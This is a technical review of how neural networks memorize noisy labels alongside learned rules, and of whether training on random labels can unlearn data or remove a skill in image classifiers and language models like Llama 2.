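A model can store an exception in at least two ways. In a lookup mechanism, it uses certain tokens or intermediate results as a key to retrieve the wrong answer, and retrieval fails if part of the key is missing. In distributed storage, many parts of the input each add some evidence for the wrong answer, so the model can still favour that answer when some of those parts are missing.

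*Reason to Rote* tested this by disabling attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. In the addition model, two important heads read the thousands digits of both numbers. Disabling them made ordinary addition much worse but reduced recall of the memorized answers less. Two other heads read the hundreds digits, which affect the first digit of the sum only through the carry. Disabling these did little damage to addition but reduced recall about as much as disabling the first pair. In the two-hop model, disabling any of the important heads also damaged correct reasoning more than recall.

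The researchers concluded that the storage is distributed. The evidence supports this but isn't conclusive, because a lookup mechanism with several redundant keys would also degrade gradually when a few heads are missing.

Other tests suggest that memorization uses the same computations as the rule. To answer the question about Adam correctly, the model first has to identify Drew, the intermediate person. Removing the information about the intermediate person from the activations made memorized wrong answers substantially less likely, even though the model could have connected each question directly to its memorized answer. It reduced the likelihood of correct answers to new questions even more.

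In the addition model, the researchers examined how memorizing one example changed a single neuron. The model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564. Before memorization, the neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, including this one. Afterwards its pattern was much the same, but its response to this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neuron activations from before memorization in the higher layers, the model lost most of its memorized answers but still added new numbers correctly.

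These models handled exceptions by slightly changing a mechanism that kept working. In terms of the three accounts, this is fairly pure memorization.

### When most of the answers are wrong

With 5% wrong labels, the rule still fits 95% of the examples, so training strongly favors keeping it. Researchers can test much higher noise levels with modular arithmetic, which works like a clock that returns to zero after a fixed number of positions. With 113 positions, for example, 100 + 50 = 37.

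Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on this kind of addition with some answers replaced at random. Without regularization, large networks could fit the false answers and still get nearly every new sum right. When the researchers removed the neurons responsible for memorization one by one from a network trained with 35% corrupted labels, it stopped giving the false answers but still followed the addition rule.

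With moderate weight decay, networks often didn't memorize the false answers at all and gave the true ones instead. With very strong weight decay, some networks learned the rule and then lost it, because their weights shrank almost to zero. This resembles the logistic regression example in the previous section.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* describes a filter that recovered the rule from networks trained with 80% label noise, where the false labels had obscured it. Knowing how these networks do addition helps explain how the filter works.

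Each neuron in the first layer has one weight for every possible value of the first number *a* and one for every value of the second number *b*. It also has an output weight for every possible answer *c*. In a network that has learned the rule, each of these three lists of weights follows a cosine wave. For a neuron that squares its input, and with θ = 2πω/113 for a whole-number frequency ω, the neuron computes

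(cos(θ*a* + φ₁) + cos(θ*b* + φ₂))²

Expanding the square gives a term cos(θ(*a* + *b*) + φ₁ + φ₂), which depends on the inputs only through their sum. The output weight for answer *c* is proportional to cos(θ*c* + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, adding up many neurons with different phases cancels the other terms and leaves a score proportional to cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For a single frequency, this score is highest when *c* is the right answer, and combining several frequencies widens its lead over the other answers.

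The networks in the experiment used ReLU units instead of squares, but their weights had nearly the same structure beneath the noise. For each neuron, the researchers found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept that frequency in all three lists, and deleted the others. Even when 80% of the training labels were false, the filtered network got nearly all new sums right. A network made from only the deleted frequencies still reproduced many of the false labels but did poorly on new sums.

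The filter forces every neuron into the shape of the known solution, but it doesn't add the rule itself. It only removes frequencies. It doesn't choose the phases, and the rule depends on φ₃ being close to φ₁ + φ₂, a relationship the researchers found in the trained weights. They also replaced the ReLU units with squares after training, without any filter, and test accuracy stayed the same or improved while the fit to the false labels got worse. So the networks probably did learn the rule, though someone who didn't know its form would have had trouble finding it. When the researchers selected whole neurons instead of frequencies, test accuracy improved much less.

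Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, could separate the two functions by removing neurons. Their example had less noise and used quadratic activations instead of ReLUs. How much a network mixes the rule with its exceptions seems to depend on such details.

The filter also worked, though less well, on a transformer, the type of network used for language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its fit to the false labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%.

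The task was less hopeless than it sounds with 80% of the answers false, because the false answers were spread over 112 possibilities. Each false answer appeared about 0.7% of the time, while the true answer appeared 20% of the time, making it 28 times as common as any single false one. When coin flips determine the labels on yes/no questions, only half of the labels are wrong, but the true answer is no more common than the false one.

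### Which labels a network learns first

In the addition experiment, the model learned the rule first and the exceptions later, which matches the usual view of how networks handle noisy labels. The classic evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network fit the training set well, then declined as the network fit the noise.

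Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the networks' decisions became by counting the images that lay so close to a class boundary that a tiny change to the pixels would change the answer. This number rose sharply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels, often with little loss of accuracy on real data. This would be hard to explain if the networks had learned real data by memorizing each example.

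*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found the opposite order in modular arithmetic experiments, where networks fit the false labels slightly earlier than the true ones. The effect appeared with several training algorithms and was stronger when fewer labels were false.

The paper explains this with the gradients. Let *g*_c be the gradient of the total loss on the clean examples and *g*_n the gradient on the noisy ones. One small training step lowers the total loss on the noisy examples in proportion to *g*_n · (*g*_c + *g*_n), and dividing by the number of noisy examples gives the average improvement per example. At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but the loss on both groups still fell. Since there were fewer noisy examples, the improvement per example could be larger for them.

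The setups differed in several ways:

| Source | Task | Training | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpit and colleagues | Digits and photographs, 20–80% of labels randomized | Stochastic gradient descent, which normally uses small batches | The real pattern |
| *Reason to Rote* | Four-digit addition, 5% of answers wrong | Batches of 2,048 out of 40,000 sums | The rule |
| *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* | Modular arithmetic, various amounts of noise | All examples in every update | False labels, by a small margin |

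Batch size is one likely reason for the disagreement. If every update includes all the examples, each false label pushes the weights in the same direction every time. With small batches, each update includes different false labels, and a change that helps with one set usually doesn't help with another. According to the paper, the effect should weaken or disappear with small batches.

The task probably matters too. Modular arithmetic is the standard example of grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described as generalization that appears long after a network has fit its training set. Until the network learns the rule, true sums are as arbitrary to it as false ones, so it has to memorize both. The early lead of the false labels is then a small difference between two kinds of memorization, and doesn't mean that noise is easier to learn than a pattern the network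 can already use.

The paper also reports the effect on MNIST, but chance explains those numbers more simply. With 5% false labels, the network matched 10.87% of the false labels and only 2.86% of the true ones after the first pass, which with full batches is a single update. Baygorrea and Gomes point out that a fair measure of memorization has to subtract the false labels a network matches by chance. After the first pass, the network got 97.14% of the clean images wrong. If it had the same error rate on the mislabelled images, and the false labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match 97.14% / 9 = 10.8% of them by chance. After the second pass, the same calculation gives 6.0%, and the network matched 6.47%. The results with 20% false labels are just as close to chance.

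So the MNIST figures show little or no early memorization. This objection applies less to the modular arithmetic results, because a chance match among 112 wrong answers happens less than 1% of the time. On the evidence so far, networks learn a pattern before the noise if the pattern is easy enough to find early in training.

### What carries over to a pretrained model

Most of these networks were small and untrained at the start, and their false labels stayed fixed. *Reason to Rote* repeated its addition experiment with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and again found the true answer in the earlier layers and the memorized one at the end. The researchers reset all the weights first, so this tests a larger network but not a pretrained one.

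Some evidence comes from pretrained models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the labels reversed. The table shows their accuracy on the task.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
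| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the true answer is still the more common one. A model that learned only the overall frequencies would give the true answer a probability of 0.6 and score 100%. The label frequencies therefore don't explain Qwen2's drop to 57.7%. Perhaps the model memorized individual reversed labels, and these affected its answers to similar reviews. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly random.

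The same study found that label noise mainly changed the layers with the most information about the task, while the models' ranking of tokens by attention changed little. It also cites earlier work on fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on noisy labels. BERT first fit the general pattern, then changed little for a while, and finally memorized the noise.

Reinforcement learning may follow a similar order. In this training, a model generates its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer matches the answer key. According to the theoretical analysis in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), correct answers can become more likely early in training even on questions whose answer key is wrong, because what the model learns from other questions carries over.

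The results on capacity apply most directly to the developer who trains on coin flips. A pretrained model can memorize a thousand fixed answers, possibly through small changes that leave its knowledge of science in place. A probe or the logit lens might then still find the true answers in the middle layers. If the labels are redrawn, the model has no fixed answers to memorize, so these experiments are much less informative about that case.

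A pretrained model has already learned the rule before it is trained on noise, so it skips the early phase in which the small networks learned it. The developer sees only what happens after that phase.

Noise training differs from these experiments mainly in that it usually includes no correct answers to the target questions. In the addition experiment, 95% of the labels were true. If an update for a false sum damaged the model's ability to add, the loss on thousands of true sums rose, and later updates repaired the damage. Even with 80% noise, the modular arithmetic networks had true answers to learn from. Training only on coin flips provides no such correction. A retain set may protect other subjects, but it normally leaves out the skill the developer wants to remove. The easiest way to fit the coin flips might still be to memorize them and leave the model's scientific knowledge intact,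 but nothing in the training would stop the model from losing that knowledge.

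## Forgetting as matching a model that never saw the data

Researchers who use random labels for unlearning have mostly worked with image classifiers, and they usually want to delete data rather than a skill. This gives them a precise standard for comparison, which is a model retrained without that data.

### The strictest sense of forgetting

Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* the retain set. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so a training procedure *A* can produce many different models from the same data. In the strictest sense, an unlearning procedure *U* succeeds if its results follow the same distribution as those of retraining. For every set *S* of possible weights,

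P(*U*(original model, *F*, *R*) ∈ *S*) = P(*A*(*R*) ∈ *S*)

If a model that had unlearned the data exactly matched one retrained without it, no test could reveal which method the developer had used, even if the test involved further training. In practice, researchers use much weaker tests. They compare accuracy on a few sets of images and run a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to guess whether an image was in its training data.

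Cadet and colleagues deleted a random tenth of their CIFAR-100 training images, 4,250 out of 42,500. The original network, a ResNet-18, recognized 98% of the deleted images and 56% of the test images. A model retrained on only the other 38,250 images recognized 55% of both. The deleted images were as new to this model as the test images, but it had learned the same 100 classes from the remaining images.

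The 1% accuracy expected from guessing is the wrong target for the deleted images. A model that scored 1% on them and 55% on all others would even reveal which images the developer had deleted. The gap between guessing and a retrained model's accuracy is larger on easier tasks. In *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with networks that store their weights at low precision. Their model retrained without the deleted CIFAR-10 images recognized 93.38% of those images and 92.64% of the test images.

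The 43 points between 98% and 55% are roughly what the original ResNet-18 gained from having trained on those particular images. For a single image, Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use an existing measure called the memorization score:

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* | trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i* | trained without *i*)

Deleting an unusual photograph with a score near 1 should usually make the model get it wrong, while deleting a typical photograph, which has a score near 0, should change almost nothing.

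If the developer deletes every image of a class, the retrained model scores 0% on that class, which is below chance. No training example had that label, so the model always predicts one of the others, perhaps with high confidence.

### Random relabelling, step by step

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed random relabelling in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2021), which also showed that a model can leak information about data that its owner has already deleted from the training set. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, describe the procedure:

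1. Start from the trained classifier and pick out the images to forget.
2. Give each of these images a label drawn at random from all the classes.
3. Mix them with the retain set, which keeps its correct labels.
4. Train on the mixture for a few passes. Santana and Cordeiro used 10, after 200 for the original model.

Some versions leave out the retain set and train only on the relabelled images. Successive Random Labels keeps the retain set and uses redrawn labels. SalUn (saliency unlearning) also restricts which weights change. It uses the gradients on the forget set to find the weights that matter most for those images, and dampens updates to the others.

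Cadet and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100. In the last column, 50% means the membership attack did no better than guessing.

| Model | Retained images | Deleted images | Test images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Redrawn random labels with retain set | 100% | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| SalUn | 98% | 49% | 51% | 49% |
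| Further training on the retain set only | 98% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set only | 34% | 33% | 24% | 55% |

Training on redrawn random labels matched the retrained model's 55% accuracy exactly, but the researchers had tuned for this. They tried 300 settings for each method and chose those that came closest to the retrained model's accuracy while defeating the membership attack. A developer who uses unlearning to avoid retraining has no retrained model to tune against. The developer can use accuracy on new images as the target instead, but only when the deleted images are a random sample.

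Further training on the retain set is a useful control because it never uses the deleted images, yet it reached the same 55%. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it was among the methods closest to the retrained model's accuracy eight times, compared with five for redrawn random labels and six for SalUn. So the forgetting may have come mostly from continued training on other images, with little contribution from the random labels.

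In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the membership attack wrongly identified the same 10% of the deleted images as training data for the retrained model, which was trained without them. Any good model probably responds to easily classified images much as it does to images it was trained on.

Training on random labels can also go too far, making deleted images look, by one measure, less like training data than they would for a model that never saw them. On CIFAR-100, Tong and colleagues used a membership score that is low when a network has barely forgotten. The score was 9.56 after gradient ascent, which left 95% of the deleted images correctly classified. It was 56.36 for a model retrained without those images and 85.62 for the model trained on random labels.

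Tong and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced each random label with the class whose probability was closest to that of the true class, and they reweighted the loss so that the forget set's large gradients no longer dominated. With random labels, the gap from the retrained model had averaged 9.89 points across three accuracies and the membership score. Either remedy alone reduced the gap to between 4 and 5 points, and the two together reduced it to 3.11. However, test accuracy was slightly lower with both remedies (67.27%) than with plain random labels (69.47%), and the retrained model reached 72.43%.

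### Shared signal and private noise

Tang and Khanna's analysis suggests why random labels might overshoot. They study a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. Each image consists of *P* patches. One patch contains a signal, *φ* or −*φ* depending on the class, and the others contain noise *ξ*ᵢ that is unique to image *i*. The weights of each filter can then be written as

*w* = *w*₀ ± *κφ*/‖*φ*‖² + (1/(*P* − 1)) Σᵢ *ζ*ᵢ*ξ*ᵢ/‖*ξ*ᵢ‖²

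Here *w*₀ is the starting value, *κ* measures how much the filter has learned of the shared signal, and *ζ*ᵢ measures how much it has memorized of image *i*'s own noise. Every retained image in a batch raises *κ* and every relabelled image lowers it, while *ζ*ᵢ depends only on image *i*'s label. In the earlier similarity formula, the signal makes different images similar to each other, and the noise adds to each image's similarity to itself.

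Training only on relabelled images would lower *κ* and make the network worse at classifying every image. With a retain set nine times as large, most of the updates push *κ* back up, so the network can reach even odds on the deleted images only by using their private noise to offset the shared signal. This would be a form of memorization, because the network would be learning which images call for an uncertain answer, even though it can't memorize labels that keep changing.

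That last step is an inference from the update equation. Tang and Khanna's theorems cover a different method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Tang and Khanna conclude that overfitting to the forget set can help when the goal is to remove particular images, but they still want the forgetting to generalize when the goal is to remove a concept.

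They also tested random labels on CIFAR-100 forget sets with high, medium and low memorization scores, each about 5% of the training data. Their measure multiplies three terms, one each for the retained, deleted and test images, and equals 100% when accuracy on all three matches the retrained model's. Random labels scored 68% on the most memorized images, 84% on the middle group and 72% on the least memorized. However, a model that does worse than the retrained model on the deleted images gets a higher score for it.

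### When retraining learns something new

Retraining a model without the deleted data can add features as well as remove them. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) constructed a case in which the retrained model learns a feature that the original model never had.

Each example in their model has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and contains two clues to it. One is a shortcut, a number equal to *cy*, whose sign always gives the label. The other is a pair of numbers, each positive or negative at random. Their product has the same sign as the label in the retained examples and the opposite sign in the deleted ones. This product is called an XOR feature because neither number predicts the label alone. The deleted examples make up a share *ε* of the data, and the researchers scaled the pairs so that, when the network trains on all the data, the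 two groups' effects on the XOR feature cancel exactly.

The network can be reduced to two quantities, a weight *a* on the shortcut and a weight *b* on the XOR feature. Its output in favour of the correct label is

retained examples: *ac* + *εb*

deleted examples: *ac* − (1 − *ε*)*b*

In the original training, *a* grows and *b* stays at zero, so the network relies on the shortcut and gets every example right. Without the deleted examples, nothing cancels the effect of the XOR feature, so *b* grows too. Because *b* comes from two weights that each speed up the other's growth, it soon outgrows *a*, and the shortcut's share of the output shrinks toward zero. The formulas imply that the retrained network is confidently wrong on the deleted examples, because (1 − *ε*)*b* far exceeds *ac*.

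Redrawn random labels on the deleted examples instead push their output to zero. Training can lower *ac* − (1 − *ε*)*b* by reducing *a* or by raising *b*, and it does both at once. It stops when

*ac* = (1 − *ε*)*b*

The shortcut remains at this point, but a newly learned feature cancels it on the deleted examples. If *ε* is 0.05 and *b* ends at 2, then *ac* is 1.9. The output on the deleted examples is 1.9 − 0.95 × 2 = 0, or even odds. On the retained examples it is 1.9 + 0.05 × 2 = 2, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.88. The shortcut contributes 95% of that output.

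Dolgova and colleagues define the strength of a feature as the variance it contributes to the network's activations. For the shortcut this is *a*²*c*², and for the XOR feature it is 2*ε*(1 − *ε*)*b*². Substituting the stopping condition gives

strength of shortcut / strength of XOR feature = (1 − *ε*)²*b*² / (2*ε*(1 − *ε*)*b*²) = (1 − *ε*)/(2*ε*)

With 5% of the data deleted, the ratio of the two weights is 9.5, while under retraining it goes to zero. Adding the retain set doesn't help, because both weights keep growing but their ratio still approaches 9.5. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance, though in some settings it takes almost as long as retraining.

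| Training | Main feature | Retained examples | Deleted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortcut | Right | Right |
| Retraining | XOR feature | Right | Confidently wrong |
| Random labels, with or without the retain set | Shortcut, if *ε* is below one third | Right | Even odds |

New examples from the deleted group would also get even odds, because the cancellation relies on a feature they all share. In an accuracy test this would look like task-specific forgetting, although the network has kept its shortcut and learned something extra. The example is very artificial, because the cancellation in the original training depends on an exact choice of scale. It shows that deletion can have this effect, but not that it often does.

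Dolgova and colleagues also show why hidden differences like these matter later. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on a set of examples but have different activations *h*(*x*) just before the output layer. Now take one training step on example *i* that changes only the output layer. The output on example *j* changes by

−*η* *g*ᵢ (*h*(*x*ᵢ) · *h*(*x*ⱼ))

where *g*ᵢ is the output error. This is the earlier similarity formula restricted to the last layer. Both networks have the same error, but if the product *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *h*(*x*ⱼ) differs between them for any pair of examples, a single step can end their agreement.

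### A test with real photographs

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for the same kind of mismatch in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups, and they deleted one class from each group, or 20% of the training data. After training with random labels and the retain set, the network correctly classified 0.4% of the deleted images, close to the retrained model's 0%. On test images, which still included the deleted classes, it scored 65.1%, compared with 70.8% for the retrained model.

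Next, they froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognize the 102 kinds of flowers in the Flowers-102 dataset. They also measured how much of what the retrained models had learned was missing from each network. They found activation patterns that recurred across 20 retrained models and checked whether each pattern had a counterpart in the network, giving stronger patterns more weight.

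| Network | Missing features (0 = none) | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| Random labels with retain set | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Random labels did worst of the eight unlearning methods in the comparison. The network lost about 15 points on a task it wasn't meant to forget, while deleting the data and retraining caused no loss. Further training on the retain set alone, without any false labels, caused a loss of almost 11 points. The methods used different settings, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the random labels, but much of the damage may have come from the extra training.

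To test whether the missing features caused the loss, the researchers copied them from retrained models into networks unlearned with SalUn and three other methods. This restored most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. But the random features are a weaker control than they look, because they were combinations of the network's own activations and so gave a linear output layer no new information. The copied features came from a better network, and almost any useful feature from it might have helped.

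Matching the retrained model's accuracy didn't guarantee matching its features. A method called Representation Unlearning came closest to the retrained model's accuracy on retained, deleted and test images, but its features on the deleted images differed from the retrained model's more than any other method's did. It also had one of the largest gaps from the retrained model after the researchers trained a new output layer on the retained images and half of the deleted ones.

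### Correcting wrong labels

Random relabelling can also be used to remove false information. Santana and Cordeiro started from classifiers trained on partly mislabelled images and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. Random labels are usually wrong too, but training on them breaks the associations the network has memorized, and the network learns the true pattern from the correctly labelled retain set.

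In one experiment, half of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, as human errors often are. Random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. On Food-101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, random relabelling raised accuracy from 71.30% to 73.10%, while retraining reached 74.19%. Relabelling took 41 minutes and retraining took 422, though the researchers ran each method only once on this dataset.

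Training on the retain set alone reached 72.84% on Food-101N, so the random labels again added little. When 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, the random labels lowered accuracy to 32.09%, compared with 36.48% for the retain set alone.

The retrained model isn't always the best target for this purpose. In another experiment, the forget set was CIFAR-100 images with arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. The original model scored 95.11% on CIFAR-10 whether these images made up 30% or 60% of the data, while the models retrained without them scored 93.77% and 90.98%. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the CIFAR-100 images helped the network learn useful features, which fits Maennel and colleagues' finding that random labels can teach a network about its inputs. But the original model's identical scores are odd. Santana and Cordeiro describe the CIFAR-100 images both as replacing CIFAR-10 images and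 as being inserted among them. If the original model trained on more genuine CIFAR-10 images than the retrained ones, that alone could explain the difference.

### Where the analogy with language skills stops

These experiments offer little evidence that random labels can remove one skill without damaging the rest of the network. When the forget set is a random sample, the retain set teaches the same skill, and a successful method should preserve it. The 55% accuracy on deleted CIFAR-100 images is therefore not evidence that noise is too weak to remove a skill that the retain set doesn't teach.

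Deleting whole classes is closer to removing a skill, but the retrained model is still a different kind of reference from a model that lacks the skill. Dolgova and colleagues' ViT-Tiny had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, before it saw CIFAR-100. Even the retrained network had probably seen many objects similar to those in the deleted classes, which may be why it did so well on flowers. To get a reference model that cannot answer science questions, a developer would have to find and remove everything in the pretraining text that teaches science.

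An image class also has its own output label, so a classifier can score 0% on the class just by never using that label. Influence unlearning, one of the methods Dolgova and colleagues tested, left the network with 100% accuracy on the deleted classes. When they replaced the output layer with one trained only on the retain set, that accuracy fell to 0%, although the rest of the network was unchanged. Science questions have no label of their own. The model answers them with "yes" and "no", which it must also use for history and grammar, so it can't forget science by no longer using one of those answers.

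## Training a language model to forget a skill with random answers

Training a model on random answers about one subject could affect its performance on other subjects that use the same answer words. To measure how far the effect spreads, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on random answers to one task at a time, with no retain set to protect its other skills, and then tested it on new questions from that task and from others. They mainly used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and repeated the experiment on GPT-J and GPT-2. These models date from 2019 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

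### How the experiment worked

The paper gives the number of tasks as 21 but names 19. They range from school science and physical common sense to detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure was the same for each:

1. Reduce every question to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random.
2. Take up to 1,000 examples each for training, validation and testing.
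3. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers for up to 100 passes, and keep the version with the best validation accuracy.
4. Train this version further on the same questions, choosing the correct or the wrong answer at random in every pass.
5. Stop after 100 passes, or earlier if accuracy on the test questions drops below 50%.

The model didn't have to write anything. The researchers counted the option with the higher average likelihood per token as its answer.

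The labels are random and redrawn, so the best output on a training question gives equal probability to each answer. According to the abstract, the model learned to give near-random predictions on the training examples. However, the text doesn't give training accuracy for individual tasks, which the memorization explanation depends on. If the model still answered a task's training questions correctly, its success on new ones would only mean that the noise had little effect on either.

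The researchers set the learning rate to 0.003 for training on correct answers and 0.0001 for training on random ones. They wanted the model to forget gradually, because a high enough rate can destroy any skill. But the 30-fold difference may partly explain why, on some tasks, the effects of training on correct answers carried over to new questions and those of training on random answers did not.

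### The forget gap and the forget ratio

Let *a* be the model's accuracy on held-out questions after fine-tuning on correct answers, and *f* its accuracy after noise training. Zhang and colleagues use two measures:

forget gap = *f* − ½

forget ratio = (*a* − *f*) / (*a* − ½)

A gap of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. A ratio of 0 means that noise training did not lower the model's accuracy, and a ratio of 1 means that the model lost all its accuracy above chance. The gap alone doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost. If a model scores 55% after noise training, the gap is 0.05 regardless of its earlier score, but the ratio is 0.89 if it scored 95% before and only 0.17 if it scored 56%.

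On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the model scored 76% after noise training, so the gap is 0.26. The paper plots the fine-tuned accuracies without listing them, but if the accuracy before the noise was 94%, for example, the ratio is (0.94 − 0.76) / (0.94 − 0.50) = 0.41. The ratio rises with *a*, which can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 2(1 − *f*), or 0.48 for SciQ. The noise therefore removed less than half of the model's skill above chance. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 50%, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1, whatever the accuracy was before.

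### What happened on new questions

The table lists accuracy on held-out questions after noise training with 100 and with 1,000 examples. In tasks with fixed answers, the answer choices for every question are the same few words, such as "yes" and "no". In the other tasks, each question has its own two choices. The last column applies the limit just derived to the results with 1,000 examples.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Answers | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Highest possible forget ratio |
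|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Whether a sentence follows, given what a pronoun refers to | Fixed | 97% | 97% | 0.06 |
| ARC Easy | School science | Own | 84% | 86% | 0.28 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | Fixed | 77% | 80% | 0.40 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Fixed | 61% | 79% | 0.42 |
| CREAK | Whether a claim is true | Fixed | 71% | 77% | 0.46 |
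| ToxiGen | Whether a text is toxic | Fixed | 80% | 77% | 0.46 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | Own | 84% | 76% | 0.48 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | Own | 71% | 69% | 0.62 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | Fixed | 63% | 66% | 0.68 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research questions | Fixed | 73% | 63% | 0.74 |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | Own | 52% | 56% | 0.88 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | Fixed | 77% | 50% | 1 |
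| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | Fixed | 71% | 50% | 1 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | Own | 66% | 50% | 1 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning twice | Fixed | 62% | 50% | 1 |
| CB | Whether one statement follows from another | Fixed | 61% | 50% | 1 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Fixed | 59% | 50% | 1 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | Fixed | 57% | 50% | 1 |
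| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | Own | 51% | 50% | 1 |

With 1,000 examples, the model fell to chance on eight of the 19 tasks and scored between 56% and 97% on the other eleven. Zhang and colleagues also describe tasks on which accuracy dropped but stayed above that of the original pretrained model, so training on noise did not fully undo even what the model had just learned from fine-tuning.

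If the model's answers to the training questions became random, WNLI and ARC Easy are good examples of memorization. The eight tasks at 50% accuracy fit either task-specific forgetting or a randomizing rule, and accuracy on a single task can't distinguish between these explanations. The results on SciQ and PIQA probably reflect some memorization and some wider loss of ability. None of these results shows that the knowledge is gone, since linear probes still recovered the answers from the model's activations.

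The table only loosely fits Zhang and colleagues' summary, which is that common sense and science skills resist forgetting while judgments about grammar and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) don't. RTE, CB and MultiNLI all test entailment, but the model scored 50% on RTE and CB and 79% on MultiNLI. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge both consist of school science questions in the same format, but the model scored 86% on Easy and 50% on Challenge. The Challenge set is made up of questions that simple methods based on word associations got wrong, so a model that had lost some of its knowledge and relied more on such associations could do especially badly on it.

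### What the stopping rule hides

The eight scores are all 50% because the researchers stopped training as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%. Without that rule, eight matching scores would be an odd coincidence, since a model that guesses on 1,000 questions scores 50% after rounding only about a quarter of the time.

The entries are harder to interpret because the researchers stopped training at the first low reading. With more training, accuracy might have stayed at chance, fallen further or recovered. A model with a true accuracy of 52% could also have produced a low reading by luck. And a model that reached 50% in the third pass gets the same entry as one that reached it in the ninety-ninth, even though the second model's skill resisted training for much longer.

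In the tasks with fixed answers, the model could also be drifting toward one answer. If "yes" is correct more often than "no", a model that increasingly answers "no" would eventually fall below 50% accuracy. The rule stops training at 50%, so the model looks as if it were guessing. To rule this out, a reader would need the share of "yes" answers or the probabilities.

However, the rule doesn't explain the main contrast. A model that still gets 86% of ARC Easy right after 100 passes is far from the threshold, and no stopping point would give a result like the one on RTE.

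### Does the number of examples matter?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples is not the main reason forgetting fails to carry over, because the level of forgetting was similar with 100 and 1,000 examples. The average scores of 69% and 65% support this, but the scores on individual tasks don't. With 100 examples, the model didn't fall to 50% on any task. On BoolQ it scored 77% with 100 examples and 50% with 1,000, and on QNLI it scored 71% and 50%. By the definitions used here, BoolQ looks mostly like memorization in the small experiment and like forgetting in the large one.

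The similarity formula from earlier predicts this kind of effect. In the worked example, training on noise for a thousand other questions halved the answer gap on a new question. With a hundred questions and the same similarities, the gap would shrink by about 9%.

Using more examples also meant more training. The researchers used batches of three examples, so 100 passes through 1,000 examples take about 33,400 updates, while 100 passes through 100 examples take 3,400. BoolQ may have needed more updates rather than more examples. Training on the 100 examples for 1,000 passes would test this.

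The MultiNLI score instead rose, from 61% with 100 examples to 79% with 1,000. Training on more noise should not protect a skill, so the difference suggests either large variation between runs or a different starting point. If the smaller experiment also used only 100 examples for fine-tuning on correct answers, the model may never have become very good at MultiNLI.

### Noise from one task, losses on another

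The researchers also trained the model on random answers for one task and tested it on another, across many pairs of tasks. How much skill the model lost depended mainly on the task being tested, and much less on the task that supplied the random answers. It lost skill on several language tasks after many kinds of noise training, but kept most of its skill on commonsense tasks. On many tasks, it lost more skill after training on another task's noise than on that task's own. For example, after training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered new science questions accurately but gave random answers on entailment tasks.

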